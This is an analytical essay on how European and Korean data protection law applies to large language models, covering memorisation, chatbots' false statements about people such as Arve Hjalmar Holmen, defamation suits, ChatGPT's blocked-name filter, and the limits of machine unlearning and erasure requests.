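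The developer has to supply the evidence that a model is anonymous. The EDPB suggests looking at how the developer chose and cleaned its sources, which training methods it used, how it limits the model's output, and how well the model resisted known attacks. It also matters who can access the model, since a model on a company's own servers faces fewer attackers than one that anybody can download. If the documentation does not show effective anonymisation, the authority may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

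The measurements count against Hamburg's general denial. Recovering thousands of passages for 200 dollars does not take disproportionate effort. Cutting a text into fragments does not anonymise it if the model can put them back in order. The Munich court reasoned similarly about copyright in the GEMA case over song lyrics.

Hamburg has a point about the average document, however. John Morris and colleagues estimated in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025) that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with eight billion weights could therefore hold about 3.6 gigabytes, far less than the trillions of words that developers use for training, so it cannot contain most of that text word for word. But according to Pesch, the Hamburg commissioner had dropped his own paper's central claim by the time of the Cologne hearing.

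The EDPB's test fits this evidence better because it is based on likelihood, but it gives no figure for "insignificant". Suppose a training set describes 100 million people and an attacker could recover the telephone number of one in a million. Each person's risk would be tiny, but the model would disclose about a hundred people's numbers. If the test is whether anybody's data can be extracted, it is easier to apply, and few large models trained on the open web would pass. Requiring each person to show a real risk to themselves would favour developers more, because hardly anyone could do so.

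Neither view is much help with the false claim that Holmen committed murder, which was not in any training data. Hamburg would let him challenge only the answer. Under the EDPB's test, the true parts of the story might be evidence that the weights contain data about him, but the false parts are not. The model may have learned his home town and number of sons from a page, or produced them by chance. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and families with three sons are not rare, so a coincidence is possible, though it is less likely for all the details together.

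OpenAI could search its training data for "Arve Hjalmar Holmen", which is an unusual enough name to search for, and the result would show whether there is anything in the data to correct. It ran a similar search in a case described in the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), after a person in the Netherlands asked for all the data about them that it had used in training. OpenAI answered that its training data are not indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything about somebody. It searched for the complainant's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified details out of future training. The Commission closed the case because the complainant did not reply.

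### What became of the complaints

noyb wanted the Norwegian authority to decide Holmen's case itself. It therefore directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company and argued that the Dublin subsidiary, for which it found 22 employees on LinkedIn, mostly did sales. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, the authority where a company has its main EU establishment leads in cross-border cases, and noyb expected little from the DPC. The argument failed. noyb's case log shows the DPC as lead authority by 30 June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026, twenty months after filing it.

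Schrems's complaint also went to the DPC. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that the Austrian authority tried conciliation in May 2024 and decided in September that it was not solely responsible. The DPC passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The complaint was still pending around the end of 2025, and no later outcome is known.

Accuracy does not seem to have been a priority for Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), its report on five years of supervising AI, has separate sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy. The DPC can still deal with false answers under other headings or in individual complaints.

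Only Italy imposed a fine. In March 2023 the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT gave false information about individuals. It suspended the ban in April on several conditions. One was that OpenAI provide a tool for people in Italy, including those who did not use ChatGPT, to have false data corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign.

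The Garante punished OpenAI for failing to notify it of a data leak, lacking a documented legal basis for training when ChatGPT launched, giving poor privacy information, having no age checks, and not carrying out an earlier information campaign as ordered. It did not punish OpenAI for false answers. The Garante kept only breaches that it regarded as finished before 15 February 2024, when OpenAI's Irish company gained recognition as its EU establishment. It sent continuing breaches to Ireland, probably including the accuracy charge.

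The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It held that once OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland, the Garante had to hand over any case it had not yet finally decided, even if the breach had ended. The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that this had been the only final decision by any European authority on ChatGPT's launch period. Poland's authority, for example, had only opened an investigation, after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained about an invented biography.

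Lawyers disagree about what happens to the Italian findings. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) presumes that the DPC will take them up. *Establish, Then Escape* (2026) doubts that the DPC can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, in which case nobody can. The problem is less serious for accuracy, because if giving false answers about people breaches the GDPR at all, the breach continues for as long as the model gives them, and the DPC plainly has jurisdiction over it.

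The Italian intervention still had some effect. OpenAI acknowledged that people without an account, such as Jonas, at first could not opt out of training, and that it added an opt-out for them after the Garante stepped in.

### Defamation in the United States

An American in Holmen's position would normally sue for defamation, which allows damages for a false statement that harms someone's reputation. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI on this ground. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. It answered that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money, although he had nothing to do with the case. Riehl soon established that the claim was false and never published it.

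On 19 May 2025 a state court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds. First, a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and its message to Riehl that it could not open the document. Second, as a public figure, Walters had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, and he had not shown even negligence. Third, he had suffered no damage, since the only reader had not believed the story.

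The last ground is hard to fault on these facts. The court's view of negligence is more generous to developers. It reasoned that OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users, and that a company would otherwise be at fault merely for offering a model that makes mistakes. The first ground could have the widest effect in later cases, because nearly every chatbot carries a warning. It applies much better to Riehl, an experienced journalist who checked the answer, than to a neighbour or employer who looks somebody up and believes the answer.

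Holmen would have had even less chance than Walters of winning a defamation case, because defamation requires that someone other than the victim receive the statement, and as far as anyone knows only Holmen saw his. The GDPR has no such condition, so he could complain before anyone else had read the story. Other American plaintiffs have done better by settling. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its AI had falsely linked him to the Capitol riot of January 2021, and they settled in August 2025.

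### Facts that nobody supplied

Notice and consent regulates the moment when a person hands over information or a company collects it, but an invented claim is never handed over or collected. The story that Holmen had killed his children was false, so no privacy policy could have described its collection and no opt-out setting could have prevented it. Refusing to let one's data be used for training may not help either, because a model that has learned nothing about Holmen can still invent something when a user asks about him, and it has fewer true facts to guide it.

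Inferred facts are only slightly easier for notice and consent to handle, because neither Mina nor the developer could list in advance what a model might infer about Jonas from her messages.

The notice that does bear on false answers is the warning to users, which tells the reader to be careful but does nothing for the person the answer describes. The Georgia court counted such warnings in OpenAI's favour, while the European taskforce did not consider them sufficient. noyb's lawyers object, in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that a company cannot spread false information and then add that everything it said may be untrue. That is too sweeping if it means that a warning never counts, since users who know that a tool is unreliable are less likely to believe it. But a warning that covers every answer equally gives a reader no more reason to doubt the one about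 Holmen than any other.

Informational self-determination has more to offer, although its usual formula, a right to decide on the disclosure of one's personal data, fits badly when the supposed fact is made up. The reasoning behind the right fits much better. ChatGPT assigned Holmen a criminal past through a process he could neither see nor influence, which is the danger the German court described in 2019. On this reasoning, he could claim a right to see the statement, have it corrected and stop its repetition, which is roughly what the GDPR's rights provide.

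German law would add the older protection against false statements. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, after a German weekly printed an interview with her that had never taken place. She had given the publisher no information that it could have misused. The protection appears to cover chatbots too. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI because its chatbot Grok had falsely claimed that Campact, a campaigning organisation, received taxpayers' money. The court treated xAI as responsible for the claim.

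Unlike the damaging statement about Holmen, the one about Jonas is true. Accuracy rules and defamation law don't help him if a chatbot correctly says that he has epilepsy, and American law on publishing private facts generally requires that the information reach the public at large. He needs a right that covers true statements, such as the GDPR's special protection for health data. The German court's 2023 demand for a separate justification when new knowledge is drawn from old data could be used to argue that this protection covers inferences too. But the remedy would have to cover more than Mina's sentence, because if she deleted that post and left up another about his year without driving, a model could again infer that he has epilepsy.

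## Removing one person from a trained model

At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". The technology news site 404 Media reported in *Not just David Mayer* that typing this name, or the names of the law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, anywhere in a prompt produced an error message and ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same effect. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) listed three more blocked names, David Faber, Brian Hood and Guido Scorza. He also noted that all of them worked normally in OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. OpenAI had put an output filter in the ChatGPT app, and the model behind the app could still produce every name.

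Some of the six had complained about ChatGPT. Hood, an Australian mayor, settled with OpenAI out of court after the chatbot invented lurid claims about him in 2023. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), his name was probably the first on the list. Scorza sat on the board of the Garante, the Italian authority that fined OpenAI. Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, reported on 4 December that at least four names were still blocked and that OpenAI would not say why. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted in Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name*, suspected that OpenAI feared legal trouble over invented claims. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* attributes the blocks to OpenAI's wish to avoid nuisance threats.

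The filter blocked true statements about Hood as well as false ones, and it affected everyone who shared a name with someone on the list. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. A filter on Jonas's full name would also affect his namesakes, and it would miss an answer that called him "the man at number 12".

A narrower filter could block only answers that connect Jonas with epilepsy. That would spare his namesakes, but the developer would have to keep a record of Jonas and his illness for the filter to use. The French data protection authority (CNIL) therefore prefers general rules to a blacklist of people who have complained (*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, 2026). Under such rules, software could detect personal data in any answer and disguise them where the system has no reason to produce them. The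 CNIL adds that a blacklist can change answers enough for an attacker to work out who is on it.

### Two definitions of unlearning

Machine unlearning changes the trained model itself, with the aim of matching a model trained without Jonas's data. A training program reads the text in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different weights, and no single model can serve as the standard. Unlearning is therefore exact if each possible model is as likely to result from it as from training from scratch without his data.

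Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between the two probabilities. Let *R* be a model retrained without Mina's post and *U* the model that an unlearning procedure produces. Let *S* be any set of models, for example all those that complete the sentence about Jonas with "epilepsy". The procedure meets the standard (ε, δ) if, for every *S*:

Pr(*U* in *S*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*R* in *S*) + δ

Pr(*R* in *S*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*U* in *S*) + δ

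ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. If both are zero, unlearning is exact. Suppose 1% of retrained models would complete the sentence correctly by chance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, at most about 1.1% of unlearned models may do so, which is nearly as good as retraining. With ε = 5, the limit is 148 times 1%, which is more than 100% and so gives Jonas no guarantee. A developer who claims to have "approximately" removed someone should therefore state both numbers.

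Developers usually can't prove that they have removed one person's data from a language model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nearly all methods with such proofs were developed for simpler models that sort things into fixed categories. Removal is also hard to check. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a report commissioned by the EDPB, cites research showing that two models with similar weights can come from training data with nothing in common. A regulator therefore can't tell from the weights whether the developer removed a document, and has to examine how the developer produced the weights.

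### Retraining and separate shards

Computer scientists began with models that make exact removal easy. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Cao and Yang introduced the idea with models that learn from a small number of sums over the training data. A spam filter that counts how often each word occurs in spam works this way, so an engineer can remove an email by subtracting its words from the counts. A neural network has no such sums, because each small change to its weights depends on all the earlier ones.

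The direct solution is to delete the person's data and retrain the model from scratch. Shrishak considers this the method that implements the GDPR's rights to erasure and correction, since correcting a fact means erasing it and then training on the right one. Retraining works well for small models, but for a large one it is expensive each time, and the developer must still have the training data.

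*Machine Unlearning* (2019), by Bourtoule and colleagues, reduces the computation needed for removal by changing how training is done. The developer divides the data into parts called shards and trains a separate model on each, independently of the others. When a user asks a question, the program combines the answers of all the models, for example by majority vote. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

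Suppose a developer uses 20 shards of equal size. If a single document mentions Jonas, the developer retrains one model on 5% of the data. If 50 documents mention him and are distributed randomly across the shards, each shard has a 95% chance of not containing any given one, and so a 0.95^50, or about 8%, chance of containing none of them. On average, the developer must retrain about 18.5 of the 20 models.

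| Documents to remove | Where they are | Shards to retrain, of 20 | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One about Jonas | One shard | 1 | 5% |
| 50 written by Mina | All in one shard, sorted by account | 1 | 5% |
| 50 about Jonas, by various people | At random | 18.5 on average | 92% |

Bourtoule and colleagues also divide each shard into slices, add them to the training one by one, and save the model before each addition. The developer can then restart from the last version saved before the document was added. If the developer trains on all the slices added so far at each stage, this saves at most a third of the shard's retraining on average.

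The second and third rows show why data from a person are easier to remove than data about a person. Mina's chats with a chatbot belong to her account, so a developer can put them all in one shard and find them when she asks. Shrishak suggests also grouping the data that people are most likely to want deleted into a few shards. A developer can't group the documents about Jonas this way, because they come from other people's accounts and from scraped pages, and some don't name him. Many small requests cause the same problem, since deleting one document for each of 50 strangers also affects 92% of the shards.

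Sharding also weakens the model. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the result as an ensemble of weak learners, because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. The 2024 review reports that complex tasks require added techniques such as transfer learning, in which every shard's model starts from one already trained on general data. For a chatbot, that general data would be the scraped web, which includes Mina's post. Sharding could then protect customers whose data arrive later, but it would not help Jonas. Developers also cannot divide up a model after training it as a whole, as Bogen and colleagues note of Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

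Shrishak describes another option that doesn't require searching for documents. Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit how much any one document can influence the model. The developer can then collect deletion requests and periodically replace the model with one trained without the data. The limit is measured by the same ε, but it weakens as more documents mention the same person. If ε is 0.1 for one document, it can rise to 5 for the 50 that mention Jonas, and the guarantee becomes as meaningless as in the earlier example.

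### Changing the weights directly

Most work on removing data from language models adjusts the trained weights instead of retraining. Training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the model's error on a sentence such as "my neighbour Jonas has epilepsy", and the simplest removal method, gradient ascent, moves it in the direction that increases that error.

The method has no built-in stopping point, because the error can increase without limit. If training continues too long, the model loses other abilities as well. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) describes the usual compromise, in which the developer trains the model to give the unwanted answers a low probability while still performing well on texts it should keep. A number λ (lambda) sets how much the second aim counts. Raising λ protects more of the model's general ability but removes less of the unwanted material.

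Preference-based methods adapt the training that makes chatbots polite, in which people or programs mark one answer as better than another. The best-known variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), uses only the worse answer. It minimises (2/β) × ln(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β), where *p* is the current probability of the unwanted answer, *p*₀ is its probability before unlearning and β (beta) is a setting. The updates to the weights shrink as *p* falls. With β = 1, they drop to about 4% of their initial strength once *p* has gone from 50% to 1%, so NPO damages the model much less than gradient ascent does. Another method trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the person.

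Editing changes a single fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), identified the layers of a network that matter most for recalling a fact about a subject, and changed the weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Editing suits Max Schrems's complaint about his date of birth better than the other methods do, because correcting a fact means replacing it. Editing is less reliable for deleting facts. Vaidehi Patil and colleagues, in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), recovered "deleted" facts from an edited model 38% of the time.

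### Tests, and what comes back

According to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a test of unlearning must check whether the knowledge is gone, whether the model still works, and whether an attacker can extract the knowledge. The early benchmark TOFU (2024) used 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors were invented, researchers could train one model on all of them and another without those to be forgotten, and compare the two. None of the methods tested at first brought the first model close to the second. MUSE (2024) tested eight methods on news articles and Harry Potter books, using six criteria that included verbatim repetition, leaks about who was in the training data, and the effect of repeated removal requests. Most of the methods stopped the model from repeating text, but only one avoided serious leaks.

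Later benchmarks, several of them listed in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), come closer to Jonas's situation. RWKU uses real people and gives the developer neither the texts to forget nor a set of texts to keep. It checks the result with 13,131 questions about the targets and 11,379 about related facts that the model should retain. Eval-DU (2025) checks whether a model can deduce a removed fact from the facts it retains, as it might deduce Jonas's epilepsy from Mina's post about his year without driving. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* adds tests for reasoning over several steps and for attempts to recover the removed information.

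Knowledge removed by unlearning often returns after a little more training. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on facts learned during the main training, so much of that information must still have been in their weights.

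Removed knowledge can return without an attacker. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights of unlearned models to four bits each, a routine way to reduce the memory a model needs. Before rounding, the models had on average 21% of the knowledge that was supposed to be removed, and afterward they had 83%. Unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's abilities change the weights only slightly, and rounding can undo those changes. A company that compresses an open model to run on its own computers could restore what the developer took out without knowing that anything had been removed.

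Newer methods make forgotten data harder to relearn. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained unlearned models again on the data they were supposed to have forgotten. Models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training quickly recovered the answers. Models treated with the paper's own method, DareU, took longer, but did not match a model retrained from scratch without the data. Any model can learn a fact through training, so the fair test is to compare how quickly models learn it. A model that relearns the data much faster than one that never saw them has probably kept traces of them.

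Damage also accumulates over repeated requests. *MLUBench* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text on unrelated tasks after a series of removals. One method's score was 0.528 after the first removal, 0.155 after the second and 0.005 after the third. Developers of a popular chatbot would have to expect a steady stream of requests, so they could not use a method that fails after three. Handling requests in batches would reduce the number of removals, but each person would have to wait.

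Unlearning can also harm the people who request it. Shrishak warns that someone who can query a model before and after a removal may work out whose data the developer removed. Some groups request removal more often than others, so a model may become less accurate for the minorities that request it most.

### Removal, suppression and the law's expectations

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, a group of nearly forty computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, reject the idea that unlearning can make a model comply with the law. They argue that people use the word for two different aims, removing particular data from training and suppressing certain answers, and that achieving one does not achieve the other.

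Suppression leaves the data's influence in the weights, as ChatGPT's name filter did. Removing the data, even by complete retraining, does not determine what the model can output. For example, an image generator trained only on freely licensed pictures still produced a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the pictures included people's holiday photos from theme parks. A privacy example closely resembles Jonas's case. A developer retrains a model without one person's data, and a user then supplies that person's address and other details. The model infers the person's state of health from what it learned about similar people.

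The scope of a removal is also unclear. If a woman asks a developer to remove pictures of herself, the developer must decide whether to include family photos and pictures in which she is a stranger in the background. Keeping those pictures leaves information about her in the data, but removing them also removes information about other people. Bogen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should ask whether a developer took reasonable steps rather than expect perfect results. They doubt that removal techniques will improve significantly soon.

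One reply is that data protection law has never required perfection. Bogen and colleagues themselves mention a 2019 EU ruling that required Google to remove links from the European versions of its search engine but not from others. The CNIL takes the same approach to models, weighing the person's interests against cost and feasibility. But a filter is less reliable than a removed link because it may fail when a user rephrases the question.

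Shrishak's report gives another reply, treating retraining as an effective way to fulfil the right to erasure. This is close to the position of Bogen and colleagues, who accept that deleting the training data may be enough when a person's complaint is that nobody asked for consent, because that complaint is about the use of the data rather than the model's answers. Deletion isn't enough for someone like Holmen, because the false murder story about him was in no training document. He needs the story suppressed in the model's answers.

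A third possible reply is that better methods could answer the critique, and DareU's resistance to relearning gives this some support. But Song Kyung-hee, who chairs Korea's PIPC, still described unlearning as an evolving technology in an August 2026 interview with Money Today, *Blocking AI personal data unconditionally is not the answer*. She said that nobody can fully verify whether approximate methods have erased everything. The critique is most convincing against a developer who claims that unlearning alone satisfies the law. It is weaker when a model repeats a phone number exactly, because everybody knows what to remove and anyone can test for it.

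### Erasure requests in Europe

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure on certain conditions, mainly that the company no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn consent, an objection has succeeded, or the use was unlawful. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* applies these conditions to false statements by AI. Inaccuracy is not one of the conditions, so Holmen would have to argue that the false answer made the processing unlawful, or rely on the separate right to correction. The right to erasure is among the GDPR rights people use most, and the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) covers a joint examination by European authorities of how companies handle it.

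Under the CNIL's guidance, a developer who receives such a request about a model must first find out whether the model has memorised anything about the person. The guidance assumes that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, which was the disputed point in the last section. The developer can ask the person for prompts that make the model output the data, search its training data if it still has them, and run its own test questions. If it can neither confirm nor exclude memorisation, it should say so. People who want their data removed must therefore often supply more information. Jonas, for example, would have to tell a company about his epilepsy to have it removed.

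Once the developer has found the data, the CNIL considers retraining the model the most effective response. The developer normally has one month to comply, or three for complex requests, and may handle several requests in one retraining. If retraining would take longer or cost too much, the developer can use filters instead, provided that it shows they are effective and that users can't get round them. It should also deliver the updated model to its customers and require them by contract to use it. Those contracts don't bind other people who have already downloaded a model and can run it without any filter.

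The developer may refuse a request if fulfilling it would be disproportionate. The CNIL gives the example of a public figure who asks to be removed from a model that correctly describes the person's office, where the cost of retraining normally justifies a refusal. In its other example, a model for insurers reveals the settlement of a customer's claim, and the developer must in principle find a solution. False accusations of crime also count heavily in the person's favour. Jonas, a private person with sensitive data, is much closer to the insurance customer than to the public figure. The CNIL adds that if the techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

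### Erasure requests in Korea

Korea's statute, PIPA, is stricter on paper. Under Article 36, in KLRI's translation, people who have obtained access to their data can demand correction or erasure without giving one of the GDPR's grounds. The company can refuse erasure only if another statute requires it to collect the data, and it must take measures to prevent anyone from recovering erased data. According to Prighter's *Correction, and Erasure of Personal Information*, the company has ten days to report that it has complied or to explain its refusal. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Suspension of Processing of Personal Information*, also gives people the right to make the company stop using their data.

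Read literally, these provisions would rule out filtering alone, because the data can still be recovered from the weights. They would also rule out approximate unlearning that is undone by rounding the weights to four bits. Song reads them less strictly. She told Money Today that the right to deletion applies to AI but that the PIPC will not prescribe unlearning or any other method. She said a developer should first filter the information out of the answers, then adjust part of the model, and consider retraining if necessary. The PIPC would judge whether the developer's efforts were sufficient, given the technical limits.

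A regulator with about 30 investigators cannot realistically demand a new training run for every request, so a reading like this was probably unavoidable. But Article 36 does not list impossibility of deletion as a ground for refusal, and a court could apply the article as written. It would be safer for the PIPC to treat the filter as temporary and require the developer to leave the data out of the next model.

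### Models trained unlawfully

All this assumes that the developer was allowed to train on the data. Where it was not, according to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024*, authorities can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. If erasing only that part is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, so authorities have to consider the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, the technical and financial feasibility, and whether the developer could remedy the breach by retraining. They may act without a complaint.

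How a breach in training affects later use of the model depends on who uses the model and what it contains. If the same company trains and runs the model, and the model still contains personal data, the authority must decide case by case whether the breach also makes running it unlawful. A company that relies on legitimate interests must count the breach against itself in the balancing test.

If another company runs the model, the EDPB expects it to have checked beforehand where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach. This is stricter than the Hamburg commissioner's view that a second company could lawfully use such a model. The developer may also have to tell the companies using its model about an erasure.

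The last case is a model that the developer trained unlawfully and then made anonymous. The EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running such a model, so the original breach does not affect its operation, although authorities can still penalise the training. Few developers could use this route at present because anonymity is so hard to prove for a large language model, but a company that did might keep the commercial benefit of data it should never have had.

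The PIPC (2025), South Korea's privacy regulator, ordered Alipay to destroy a scoring model because users had not consented. The payment company Kakao Pay had given Alipay data on about 40 million users, which Alipay used to build a score for Apple that estimated whether a customer would have enough money for a payment. *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, describes the order as a precedent and contrasts it with European authorities' focus so far on the underlying data. Edaily, a Korean business newspaper, reports that the Seoul Administrative Court rejected a lawsuit by Kakao Pay in June 2026. That suit concerned the sanctions on Kakao Pay, not the order to Alipay.

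The Alipay model was more like Everalbum's than like the model behind a chatbot. It did one job with data from a known source, and its owner could build another. Destroying a general language model over one forum post would rarely pass the proportionality test, though it might if the developer had ignored the law throughout its data collection and refused to retrain.

### What is left when exact removal is infeasible

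Informational self-determination still gives Jonas a claim, but a weaker one than deletion from the model. Under the GDPR he can demand that the developer look for him, tell him what it found, delete Mina's post from the dataset, block the answer and leave the post out of the next model. A developer that does all this arguably allows him the "substantial influence" that the German court spoke of between private parties. A developer that only adds his name to a blacklist does not, because the data remain in the next training run. In Korea he can ask for the same steps, and the text of the statute would support him in demanding more.

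Notice and consent gives people no general right to be removed from a trained model, so whether removal is feasible matters only when a company broke a promise or a state law such as California's applies. In an FTC case, a company that cannot remove one person's data can be made to destroy whole models, as Everalbum was.

The same pattern holds for authors under copyright. Bogen and colleagues note that US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, so a developer that cannot remove a book from a model risks losing the model. A finding of fair use removes that risk, as it did for Anthropic's models. Jonas has no copyright to enforce.

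The EDPB's 2024 opinion also suggests that developers could wait for a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and training on it, offer an unconditional opt-out during that time, and grant erasure even where Article 17 does not require it. Removing Jonas would then mean deleting one text from the dataset before training, which takes a single search if he knows the address of Mina's post. He would still have to learn about the dataset before the period ended.
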